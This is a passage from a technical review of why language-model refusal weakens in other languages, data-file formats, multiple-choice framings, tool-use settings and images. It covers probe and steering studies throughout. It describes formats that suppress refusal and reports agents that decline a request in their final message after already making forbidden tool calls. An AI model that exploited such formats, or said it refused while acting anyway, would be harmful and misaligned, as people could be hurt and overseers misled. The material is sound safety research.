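If the new format also moves every request by −0.6 along the refusal axis, harmful requests score 0.4 and the model does not refuse them, even though they still score 1 more than harmless ones. If the format instead moves every request by +0.6, harmless requests score 0.6 and the model refuses them along with the harmful ones. In a third case, the format does not move harmless requests, but the contribution of harm shrinks from 1 to 0.1, so harmful requests score 0.1, barely above harmless ones. This report calls these three failures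 shift, entanglement and lost separation.

Real requests vary, so the scores in the table follow a bell curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts if a developer could choose the best threshold for each format.

| Case | Average score, harmless | Average score, harmful | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | Correct with best threshold |
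|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 0 | 1 | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| Shift | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0% | 31% | 99% |
| Entanglement | 0.6 | 1.6 | 69% | 100% | 99% |
| Lost separation | 0 | 0.1 | 1% | 2% | 60% |

Shift and entanglement both produce a 31-point harm gap, but through opposite errors. In both cases, the information needed to classify inputs correctly is intact, and a different threshold would recover nearly all of the lost accuracy. With lost separation, even the best threshold does little better than chance.

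Shift and entanglement also require different training data. Under shift, a widest-margin classifier can find the right boundary from a single harmful example in the new format. It learns to score requests by x + 0.6y, where x is the position on the refusal axis and y the position on the format axis, which cancels the shift exactly. A harmless example would not help, because the old boundary already classifies harmless requests correctly. Under entanglement, a harmless example helps instead, because it leads the classifier to score requests by x − 0.6y. A developer who responds to every failure by adding harmful examples would therefore make no progress against entanglement.

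Under lost separation, new examples help only if the distinction survives on some other axis or if training changes the representation itself.

### Signs of each in language models

Refusal rates give a rough indication of which failure has occurred. If scores follow bell curves of equal spread, the distance between harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations, is

d′ = q(r_harmful) − q(r_harmless),

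where q converts a refusal rate into a position on a standard bell curve. Zhang and colleagues found that Tülu 3 made mostly false refusals with lookalike letters and mostly missed refusals with bold ones. By this formula, its refusal rates imply a separation of about 2.6 in plain English and between 1.4 and 1.5 in both encodings. Both encodings thus seem to have cut the separation by nearly half. The lookalike letters also moved requests toward refusal, and the bold letters moved them away from it.

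These estimates come from 100 requests per condition, and behaviour alone cannot show where the loss occurs. The separation would also appear to shrink if the model recognized harm as well as before but its later decisions became more erratic. The formula also doesn't help with Llama 3.1 8B and lookalike letters, because the model refused almost everything.

In some formats the separation disappears because the model cannot read the request. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested five open models on 2,100 altered prompts. Some alterations reduced harmful replies almost to zero while sharply increasing failures to understand the request.

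Separation can also weaken in ordinary languages. Balani and Panda (*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, 2026) trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless English requests, then tested it without retraining on machine translations into nine languages. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

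The result depended on which harmless requests Balani and Panda used. With everyday instructions, the probe scored at least 0.977 in every language on Qwen 2.5 7B. They then used XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, along with similarly worded harmful requests.

| Language | Everyday harmless requests | Dangerous-sounding harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
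| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed nearly the same pattern. Balani and Panda were replying to an earlier study in which Aziz and colleagues tested clearly harmless requests and concluded that the representation of harm survives translation. In the terms of the example above, Aziz and colleagues concluded that there was a shift, while Balani and Panda found that separation was lost in the languages with the least training text.

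Poor translation is unlikely to explain all of the drop in the probe's score. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. The match was almost the same for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but the probe's score fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The measure is based on overlapping letters, though, so it can miss the loss of the one word that made a request harmful.

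Languages with little training text also tend to need more tokens per word. Once the analysis controlled for tokens per word, the amount of training text no longer had a statistically reliable effect, and nine languages are too few to separate the two effects.

A larger gap in the argument is that the probe was trained only on English. A low score in Amharic shows that the English direction does not separate harmful from harmless Amharic requests, but a probe trained on Amharic might find a different direction that does. That result would still fit the second view, since the model's representation of harm would depend on language. But it would also mean that the model has information about harm in Amharic requests, and that some Amharic safety examples could teach the model to use it.

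Probes for harm can depend on wording even within English. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that classified over 98 percent of requests correctly when the test requests came from the same collections as the training ones. Probes trained on one collection of harmful requests recognized between 0 and 43 percent of the harmful requests in two others. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of requests with something innocent but kept the phrasing, the probes labelled most of the resulting requests as harmful. Paraphrasing these requests restored accuracy to between 83 and 100 percent.

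The probes had evidently learned to recognize phrasing. This is weaker evidence about the models themselves, because phrasing was the easiest way to separate the examples in these collections. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original test. However, the same problem can arise in refusal training. If the harmful examples share a style that the harmless ones lack, the model can reduce its training loss by learning that style.

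The form of the requested answer can affect refusal as much as the form of the question. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked exam questions about biological, chemical and computer security hazards with and without multiple-choice options. Llama 3.1 8B refused some of the open-ended questions most of the time but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions.

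The cosine similarity between the model's activations and a refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that the model usually refused. For multiple-choice versions of the same questions, it was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. In multiple-choice form, the similarity no longer differed between questions the model would usually refuse in open form and questions it would always answer.

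The effect came from the instruction about the answer format, not from the options. With the options present but no such instruction, the probability that the reply would start with the usual first word of a refusal was about 0.5. Adding an instruction to reply with a single letter reduced it to about 0.05. The loss of similarity was much weaker in Qwen3 8B, and the samples were small. Epifantsev and colleagues also measured only the refusal direction, so Llama may still have represented the harm along another direction while preparing to answer with a letter.

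### A format direction orthogonal to refusal

In the two-dimensional example, a format affects refusal only by moving requests along the refusal axis. *Multi-Axis Refusal Modulation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a preprint on data-file formats, reports a result that fits this less well. It compares malicious requests in prose with versions that use matching words but are written in JSON, YAML, TOML and S-expressions, which are formats for structured data. Llama 3.1 8B refused these versions substantially less often than prose. XML, another structured format, was an exception, so structure alone cannot be the cause.

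The four formats that the model refused less often clustered together in its activations. The study computed the direction from the average activation for prose requests to the average for requests in these formats, then added it to the activations while the model ran. This reduced refusal, and adding more of the direction reduced it further. Yet the direction was largely orthogonal to the standard refusal directions. The suppression also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3 Medium, though some models complied instead of refusing and others gave evasive replies.

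By the theorem's standard, a well-organized representation should have a format direction orthogonal to harm. If refusal were a linear readout along the refusal axis, a shift orthogonal to that axis would never change whether the model refuses.

The simple picture may explain the shift. A format vector that is "largely orthogonal" to the refusal axis can still overlap with it slightly, and that overlap matters if the format moves activations far. A format vector of length 6 with a cosine similarity of −0.1 to the refusal axis moves requests by 6 × (−0.1) = −0.6 along that axis, which is the shift in the example. A small cosine similarity is therefore not enough to rule out a shift unless researchers also report how far the format moves activations.

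Refusal may depend on more than one direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) contrasts the single direction that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found with later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who identified several independent directions and cones of directions that control refusal. A format could be orthogonal to one of these directions and still affect refusal through another.

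Models may not represent harm as a single quantity either. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) compared two kinds of danger in records of AI agents using software tools. In the first, a message is openly harmful. In the second, every message looks innocent but the action is unsafe in context, such as making a payment when the user asked only for a review. The directions representing the two were nearly orthogonal. Directions for the same kind of danger, computed from separate halves of the data, had a cosine similarity of 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, so unreliable estimates don't explain the result. A refusal rule learned from openly harmful messages could therefore miss actions that are unsafe only in context, even if format had no effect.

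Jiao and Anderson combined both kinds of evidence in a probe that classified whole records as safe or unsafe. The probe averaged 80.7 out of 100 on six benchmarks when its training data included examples from all six. When they left each benchmark out of training in turn, the average fell to 62.6. A probe that can use several directions still has to learn which ones matter in each setting.

The last possibility is that the network between the measured layer and the reply is not linear. Attention and the MLPs transform activations in ways that depend on their current values, so a change orthogonal to refusal at one layer can reduce the refusal component several layers later. For example, a direction that marks the input as a configuration file might lead later layers to process the text as data to complete rather than as a request to judge. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes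 a linear readout makes the decision.

The data-file result therefore supports the claim that format influences refusal, but counts against the idea that it must do so by imitating or cancelling harm on one axis. Tracing the added direction through the later layers would distinguish a shift along that axis, which would be visible immediately, from an effect of later processing, which would appear only further on.

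### One cause at two levels?

A defender of the first view can accept this evidence and reply that representations are learned from data. In Uselis and colleagues' 2025 experiments, clean sums appeared only after training on most of the combinations. In their 2026 experiments on artificial data, sums and right angles emerged more clearly as the number of parts grew. An and Du found that networks trained only on single-action commands had about three times the homomorphism error of networks that had also seen longer commands, and generalized worse. Too few formats in the training data and activations that mix harm with format could then be two descriptions of the same failure.

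The reply is largely right about where representations come from, but the two views still differ. Most of the data that shape a model's representations are pretraining data, whereas the first view is that the safety data are at fault. Balani and Panda's probe did worst in the languages with the least text available for training. If a model can hardly tell harmful from innocent requests in Amharic, its developer may need more Amharic text of every kind. Training it on a few hundred Amharic refusals might only teach it to refuse requests in Amharic, whether or not they are harmful.

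The same data can also lead to different representations. An and Du's penalty changed both the representation and the accuracy without new examples, though it is unclear why because of how they define the error.

The two views also make different predictions about a format that is absent from the safety data. If refusal spreads only through substitutions that the data support, adding refusals in Korean and Swahili should not improve refusal in an encoding that shares no examples with either language. If the added languages lead the model to represent harm separately from format, the model should also refuse more harmful requests in that encoding, without a matching rise in refusals of harmless ones.

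A complementary experiment would keep the safety data fixed and penalize differences between a model's activations for the same request in two formats. The penalty would have to preserve the information the model needs to answer in the right language. If the penalty improved the harm gap in a third format, the representation was at least part of the problem.

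## Third view: harm is recognised but refusal does not follow

A model may detect that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. On this view, when a harmful request is in Swahili, or in a setting with software tools, the model's activations represent it as harmful, but this does not trigger the later steps that should produce a refusal. Developers would then only need to connect the existing representation to refusal, rather than teach the model to recognise harm in the new format.

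A simple rule makes the view easier to test. Suppose a model refuses content c in format f when

s(c, f) > τ(f).

Here s is the harm score, the position of the request's activation along the harmfulness direction, and τ is the score at which refusal begins. A new format can lower s or raise τ, and either change reduces refusals in the same way. A probe's AUROC does not distinguish these cases, because it depends only on the ranking of requests, which stays the same when every score falls by the same amount. Adding the harmfulness direction while the model runs is more informative, as is comparing refusal rates at equal harm scores.

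| Fault in the new format | Can a probe rank harmful above harmless? | Refusal at equal harm scores | Effect of adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not represent harm | No | No meaningful comparison | Harmful and harmless requests refused alike |
| Harm scores are too low | Yes | Same as in plain English | Refusal returns |
| The threshold is too high | Yes | Lower than in plain English | Refusal returns if the addition is large enough |
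| The score has no link to refusal | Yes | Lower than in plain English | Little or none |

Strictly, the third view covers only a high threshold or a missing link. A low score is the shift described under the second view, although some researchers call it a failure to act.

### One refusal direction for many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 percent of the harmful requests in English, 29.2 percent in Korean and 82.9 percent in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B was the safest of the three models in this comparison, but it complied with 56.6 percent in Yoruba.

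They then computed a refusal direction from English requests and removed it while the models answered in other languages. Refusal largely disappeared in all of them. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests had the same effect. Adding a direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba, Gemma's compliance fell only from 58 to 28 percent. In most of these languages, then, the later layers seem to turn the same signal into refusal.

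Wang and colleagues explained the remaining failures much as the second view does. They found that harmful and harmless requests lie closer together outside English, and measured this with the silhouette score. For each request, the score compares the average distance a to requests of the same kind with the average distance b to requests of the other kind:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The average is near 1 for compact, distant groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama it was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. By this measure Llama separates harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with only 3.5 percent of harmful requests in German, so weak separation at that layer cannot be the whole explanation. The harmful requests that the models answered lay between the harmless and refused groups, where requests with slightly low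 harm scores would also lie.

### Harm scores in 23 languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (June 2026), Aziz, Hanif and Koto disputed the explanation based on weak separation. They extended the same dataset to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The table shows refusal rates averaged over Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

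| Share of web text | Languages | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 10, including English and Japanese | 87.9% | 1% | 87 points |
| 0.1 to 1% | 7, including Korean and Hindi | 78.9% | 2% | 77 points |
| Under 0.1% | 6, including Swahili and Amharic | 43.9% | 10% | 34 points |

A single harmfulness direction, computed from the ten languages with the most text, was used to score requests in all the others. It separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, including several in which the model answered most of the harmful requests. The model's failures to refuse in those languages therefore cannot be due to a complete lack of information about harm.

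Harmful requests scored lower on average in the six languages with the least text. When Aziz and colleagues added increasing amounts of the direction, Qwen's refusals in these languages recovered, but this took larger additions than in the other languages. The paper's title describes this as a failure of action, but if a stronger signal restores refusal, the steps that turn the signal into a refusal must be working. For the requests that recovered, the problem looks more like a low score than a missing connection between the score and refusal, although a higher threshold for refusal would also fit the results.

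The AUROC figures probably overstate how well the models recognize harm, because they come from comparing harmful requests with everyday instructions, the easier of the two comparisons Balani and Panda made.

### A repair with 64 examples

Aziz and colleagues also built a repair that does not change the model's parameters. They computed a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, reduced these to a ten-dimensional summary, and trained a logistic classifier on it. The training data included 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language, which also helped set the classifier's threshold. The system adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations if the classifier labels a request harmful, and removes that direction otherwise.

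These are the average harm gaps, in percentage points, in the six languages with the least text.

| Model | No repair | Repair without target-language examples | Repair with 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

A few dozen examples cannot teach a model much about harm in Swahili, so the improvement is good evidence that the model already had much of the necessary information. But the repair closed only about two fifths of the distance to the 87-point gap seen in high-resource languages. It also made Llama worse until the classifier had examples in the target language.

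The repaired models still answered some harmful requests. In some cases the classifier had wrongly labelled the request harmless, and in others it had correctly labelled the request harmful and the system had added the direction, but the model answered anyway. Classifier errors accounted for 94 percent of these failures in Gemma and about half in Llama. In Qwen, 68 percent of the failures came after the system had added the direction. The extreme case was Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier caught 83.6 percent of harmful requests, but the model still answered 52.1 percent of all harmful requests after the system had added the direction.

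A missing link between recognising harm and refusing would produce failures of this kind, but they could have other causes. Aziz and colleagues used one fixed strength per model, taken from the high-resource languages, although they had found in their own experiments that other languages need more. Qwen may also have little ability to refuse in Amharic, since without the repair it refused 4.4 percent of harmful requests and 5.4 percent of harmless ones. On the same model, Balani and Panda's English probe did little better than chance on Amharic requests that sounded dangerous, so the direction may not represent harm in Amharic.

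Aziz and colleagues also tested harmful requests that native speakers had written or edited in Indonesian and related languages, including Javanese and Sundanese. In one version of the test, they added the direction to every harmful request, so classifier mistakes could not affect the results. Refusal rose from 6 to 72 percent in Qwen, from 15 to 93 percent in Gemma and from 16 to 62 percent in Llama. The direction clearly affects refusal in these languages, but Llama still answered more than a third of the harmful requests.

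### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only one of the original 14 languages with very few resources. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) therefore repeated the analysis in October 2026 with three more languages on one model, Qwen 2.5 14B.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | After adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
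| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Adding the English direction nearly eliminated harmful answers in Belarusian, as Wang and colleagues would predict. In Bashkir and Tajik, the same addition still left more than 40% of harmful requests answered. Harmful and harmless requests also overlapped heavily in these two languages, so the second view explains their results at least as well as the third.

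Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik requests did little even in their own languages. To allow for the high rate of harmful answers at the start, Ivanova measured how much of the remaining room for harmful answers the removal of a direction used up:

Δ = (answered after − answered before) / (1 − answered before).

A value of 1 means no refusals remain. Removing the English direction in Bashkir gives (0.98 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or about 0.8. Removing the Tajik direction in Tajik gives 0, and removing the Bashkir direction in Bashkir gives −1.3, because the model then answered fewer harmful requests than before. So whatever separates harmful from harmless requests in these languages at that layer does not cause refusal.

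At layer 30, where Ivanova applied steering, the Bashkir direction was almost orthogonal to the English one. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25. If refusal is determined around layer 30, information about harm in Bashkir may appear too late to affect it. Steering at the later layers could test this.

Ivanova checked the machine translations through related languages (Russian, Turkish and Farsi) rather than as a native speaker, and confidence is lowest for the Bashkir translations. The results after adding the direction cover only harmful requests, so they do not show how many harmless requests the model would then refuse.

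### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Many assistants can now use tools, which are functions the developer describes to the model, such as one that searches patient records or makes a payment. The model can answer in words or write a tool call, which names a function and its inputs, and other software carries out the call. To refuse a request in this setting, the model has to decline in words and also not make the call.

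In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether models that refuse a request in text also avoid attempting it through tool calls. They gave six leading models of early 2026 simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance and medicine. Their main measure counts the runs in which a model attempted a forbidden call but declined the request in its final message. Even when the standing instructions told models to check authorization and decline improper requests, this happened in 219 runs, or about 5 percent, and at least once with each of the six models.

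Of the runs in which they declined in words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still made a forbidden tool call in 1.0 percent, the lowest share of any model, and DeepSeek V3.2 in 31.3 percent, the highest. When the instructions instead encouraged tool use, the share was 7.2 percent for Claude and 79.3 percent for GPT-5.2.

Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message, which came after all the tool calls. A refusal there does not show that the model recognised the harm before it acted, even if a refusal in the model's own words might seem better evidence of recognition than any probe. A model could request some records, see that they were private, and only then decline. It would have recognised the harm late, rather than recognising it and acting anyway.

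The models' written reasoning gives some evidence that they can recognise a risk before acting unsafely. In 222 of 254 unsafe runs by Claude, the reasoning acknowledged the risk before the model went ahead, though the count is approximate because a keyword search sorted the runs. In one run, the model correctly identified an attempt at manipulation but called the tools anyway because it mistakenly assumed that their own access controls were a sufficient safeguard. This is different from a signal that fails to reach the output.

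Overall safety rates make a model look safe if it rarely uses tools, just as they would if it refused everything. With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80 percent of runs, compared with 21 to 33 percent for the other models, but it made no tool calls at all in 74 percent of runs. Among runs with at least one call, only 11 to 24 percent had no forbidden calls, depending on the model.

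### Restoring the refusal signal

To look inside the models, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matched triples of requests in October 2026. Each triple had a chat version, an ordinary version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure. They measured

divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call) / (requests refused in chat).

The score counts only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model cannot score high just by rarely refusing. Added pressure changed the results much less than the tools did, so the table uses the version without it.

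| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence | AUROC for unsafe calls | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 0.81 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 0.76 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 0.86 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 0.79 | 90% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 0.77 | 34% |

The last two columns concern a refusal direction that Gupta and colleagues computed from harmful and harmless chat requests. In four of the five models, the activations moved down this direction when tools were present. A low position also predicted an unsafe call in all five. To test whether the drop caused the calls, they replaced each request's position in the tool setting with its position in chat:

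x′ = x + (p_chat − p_tool) r̂,

where p is the position along the refusal direction r̂. If a weakened signal were the whole cause, this should have restored refusal. Only Gemma came close, and it had made few unsafe calls to begin with.

Most of the prevented calls were not replaced by safer ones. In Qwen, 15 percent of unsafe calls disappeared and 9 percent became safe. Of the calls the models still made after the change, 80 to 96 percent were unsafe. The direction therefore seems to influence whether a model uses a tool more than how safely it uses it. The AUROC figures are also less impressive because 73 to 100 percent of calls on harmful requests were unsafe, so predicting an unsafe call was nearly the same as predicting any call. Adding enough of the direction to eliminate nearly all unsafe calls also stopped most harmless tool use or garbled the output.

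The direction may be a poor measure of recognition or refusal, so the result does not prove that the rest of the failure lies between them. Removing the direction in chat should reduce refusal. It did in Command R, Mistral and Llama, but refusal of harmful requests rose from 78 to 94 percent in Qwen and from 66 to 100 percent in Gemma. The versions with tools also mentioned the tools explicitly, so the wording changed along with the setting.

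### Equal harm scores, different verdicts

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated these changes by keeping each request's text fixed and varying only the instructions and tools around it. They tested eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Telling a model that it was an agent had little consistent effect. Showing it the relevant tools reduced refusal in all eight, even when the instructions asked for an answer in ordinary English. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94 percent of harmful requests in chat, 55 percent with the tools visible, and 10 percent when told to use them. The figures for Gemma 4 12B were 94, 87 and 78 percent.

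A harmfulness direction computed from chat still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the tool setting, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91. Rodríguez and colleagues then compared refusal at equal harm scores, to test whether lower scores or a higher threshold for refusing explained the difference between settings. In chat, the models refused almost regardless of the score, while with tools they refused mainly when it was high. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, refusal was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. This is the best evidence for the third view, because a drop in the harm score alone would not produce it.

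This interpretation depends on the harm score meaning the same thing in both settings, but other results from the same study cast doubt on that. The harmfulness directions for chat and tools had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71, whereas directions computed from separate halves of one setting's data had similarities of at least 0.94. Different neurons also contributed to the chat and tool directions. In the seven models where every parameter is active for each token, disabling the neurons most important to the harm score in one setting lowered that setting's score more than disabling those most important in the other. If a model computes harm partly differently when tools are present, two requests with equal scores on a common scale may not be equally harmful by the model's own measure. Some of the apparent change in threshold could then be a change in how the model represents harm.

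The size of the change is also uncertain, because in five of the eight models the chat threshold was below the scores of all the harmful requests. Rodríguez and colleagues switched off extended reasoning where they could. Their experiments cannot show which stage of training produced the difference, or whether training on written refusals contributes to it.

### How the tools are described

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, concluded that tools weaken the representation of harm. They paired each of 400 harmful requests with a harmless version, changed as little as possible. On Llama 3.1 8B, a direction computed from chat separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.927 in chat and 0.740 with tools. Rodríguez and colleagues had found a fall from 0.947 to 0.809 in the same model. The two studies measured similar losses and differ mainly in whether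 they emphasize the separation that remained or the loss.

Much of the loss came from the format of tool descriptions, which developers normally write in a schema, a machine-readable layout with brackets and named fields. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the same descriptions as ordinary text, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.885. When they kept the schema but replaced the meaningful words with nonsense, it rose only to 0.776. They suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate the schema with taking action.

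They also built a safeguard that helps test the third view. Before acting, the model answers a separate question about whether the request is unsafe. If it answers yes, the software blocks the tools and starts a refusal. This links the model's behaviour to its stated judgement. If the lack of this link were the main problem, the safeguard should work well however the developer describes the tools.

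The test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so if we count every mishandled harmless request as a refusal, the harm gap is twice the accuracy, minus 100 percentage points.

| System, average of four models | Accuracy | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 60.9% | 22 points |
| Separate judgement, tools described in a schema | 65.0% | 30 points |
| Separate judgement, tools described in ordinary text | 79.6% | 59 points |

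Forcing the link added 8 points, and changing the descriptions added another 29. The schema evidently interfered with the model's judgement, even when judging was its only task. In this experiment, most of the improvement came from better recognition.

### Information that a model has but may not use

The case for the third view rests partly on probes, which can find information that a model does not use. This problem also arises in tasks unrelated to safety. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared twelve models' internal representations of simple phrases with their answers. One task tests whether a sentence about a "new record" implies the same sentence about a "record". Another tests whether an adjective carries over to a broader category, since a red car is a red vehicle but a small elephant is not a small animal. A third tests whether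 models correctly classify a trenchcoat, but not a turncoat, as a kind of coat.

Classifiers and similarity measures applied to the models' activations did better than chance throughout, and their results changed little with model size or instruction tuning. The scores for the models' answers varied much more. On the first task, Llama 2 7B scored 78 out of 100 before instruction tuning and 18 after it. On the second, five of the twelve models scored 33.3, the score a model gets if it always gives the same answer and both answers are equally common. Such a model may still represent the difference internally, just as a model that refuses everything may still distinguish harmful from harmless requests.

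A gap between representation and behaviour therefore need not have a cause specific to refusal. But Dhar and colleagues note that their probes do not show whether the models use the information. The comparison also favours the probes, because on the first two tasks a classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the models had to answer from a prompt. The classifier may have performed some of the composition.

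The evidence on refusal is stronger. A direction computed from high-resource languages uses no labelled Swahili examples, so its success in Swahili cannot come from learning Swahili answers. Adding or removing the direction also changes the models' behaviour. However, showing that a direction can control refusal does not establish that the model normally relies on it to judge requests. For example, Arditi and colleagues steered a model into refusing a question about yoga even though it had not detected any harm in the question.

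## Images, video and sound: how far a refusal signal learned from text reaches

A refusal direction computed from English requests also controls refusal in many other languages, but all of those requests reach the model as text. Pictures and recordings first pass through an encoder with its own training, so they are a harder test of whether a model has one signal for harm. On the second view, the model represents harm differently in each format, so a direction computed from text should not separate harmful pictures from harmless ones. On the third view, the model recognises harm but does not act on it, so the direction should separate them even though the model answers both. The first view is mainly about training data, so experiments on trained models test it less directly.

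### Refusal in two generations of models

Red teamers, people who look for ways to make models misbehave, wrote 363 harmful requests, each in a text-only version and a version that combined text with an image. Researchers tested both versions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, and later on a successor to each. Human raters found GPT-4o's replies at least mildly harmful 30 percent of the time for text and 9 percent with an image. Qwen VL Plus did worse with images, going from 31 percent for text to 47 with an image. Among the successors, the rates for the two versions were nearly equal for GPT-5 (26 percent for text, 27 with an image), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (20 and 19) and Qwen Omni (33 and 35). Only Pixtral Large's rates still differed much, at 60 percent for text and 50 with an image.

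Refusals changed even more. In a statistical model fitted to the ratings, GPT-4o had an 83 percent chance of giving a stock refusal when the prompt included an image and a 40 percent chance when it didn't. Stock refusals made up 63 percent of the ratings for GPT-4o but 0.4 percent for GPT-5. Yet raters found no harm at all in 73 percent of cases where GPT-5 engaged with the request, as one would expect after OpenAI began rewarding safe and helpful replies instead of refusals. A falling refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that these models are becoming less safe.

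The near-equality in the newer models is also weak evidence about how they handle harmful pictures. In 211 of the 363 image versions, the words were harmful and the picture was harmless, and the picture carried the harm in only 63. The researchers tested no harmless requests, and some success rates in their text don't match their tables, so only the large differences deserve much weight.

Models refuse less often when the harm is only in the image. D'Incà and colleagues paired images of harmful activities with either an openly harmful written request or a neutral one. Five models refused 77 to 97 percent of the pairs with a harmful request and 17 to 65 percent of those with a neutral one. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop in a pilot test, from 98.3 percent safe replies when the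 words expressed the harm to 53.3 percent when the image did.

### Steering pictures with a direction from text

To find out whether the text signal reaches pictures at all, D'Incà and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each of several models from about 100 harmful instructions and 100 harmless ones, keeping only those the model had refused or accepted as expected. They then showed the models safe and unsafe images, asked for captions, and strengthened whatever component each activation x already had along the direction:

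x′ = x + α(x · r̂)r̂,

where r̂ again has length one and α sets the strength. In most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, although no picture had gone into computing the direction. But it also produced many false refusals. At one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4 percent of the safe images.

The formula pushed both safe and unsafe images toward refusal because both had a large component along the refusal direction in activation space. D'Incà and colleagues measured their separation as the average cosine similarity of unsafe images to that direction minus the average for safe images. This difference was small in all three models they examined, and close to zero in Gemma 3.

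Their correction uses only plain images in random colours, so it needs no harmful pictures. They averaged each model's activations on these images and subtracted that average from its activation on every real image. Afterwards, the activations for unsafe images were closer to those for refused text requests, and the activations for safe images were closer to those for accepted requests. The separation score rose in all three models. Using eight coloured images worked about as well as using 128.

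This re-centring uses the coloured images only to set a zero point. The information about harm was already in the activations. Suppose a safe image scores 5 along the refusal direction, an unsafe one scores 6, and the coloured images average 5.5. Re-centring changes the first two scores to −0.5 and 0.5, which still differ by 1, because subtracting the same vector from every activation cannot change the distances between them. The cosine score rises because re-centring removes a component that all the images share, which had made up much of each vector's length.

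The full method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering, acts only on inputs whose re-centred score is positive. It moves each input's activation toward refusal by its distance from the average accepted or average refused text request, whichever is nearer, so that the activation stays close to those the model normally produces. An automatic procedure picks the layer using text requests and the coloured images. The table gives refusal rates in percent and harm gaps in percentage points. The last column gives the harm gap without re-centring, with the rest of the method unchanged.

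| Model | Unsafe, before | Safe, before | Unsafe, steered | Safe, steered | Gap, steered | Gap without re-centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 0.1 | 43.3 | 1.3 | 42.0 | 22.4 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 60.8 | −2.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 | 0.5 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 60.1 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 0.1 | 78.5 | 2.2 | 76.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 0.1 | 51.1 | 0.6 | 50.5 | 61.1 |

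Steering widened the harm gap in every model. Re-centring was necessary for InternVL and for Molmo2, which refused nearly everything without it. In the two Qwen models, the gap was larger without re-centring because the extra refusals of unsafe images outnumbered the extra refusals of safe ones. The component that images share evidently interferes more in some models than in others.

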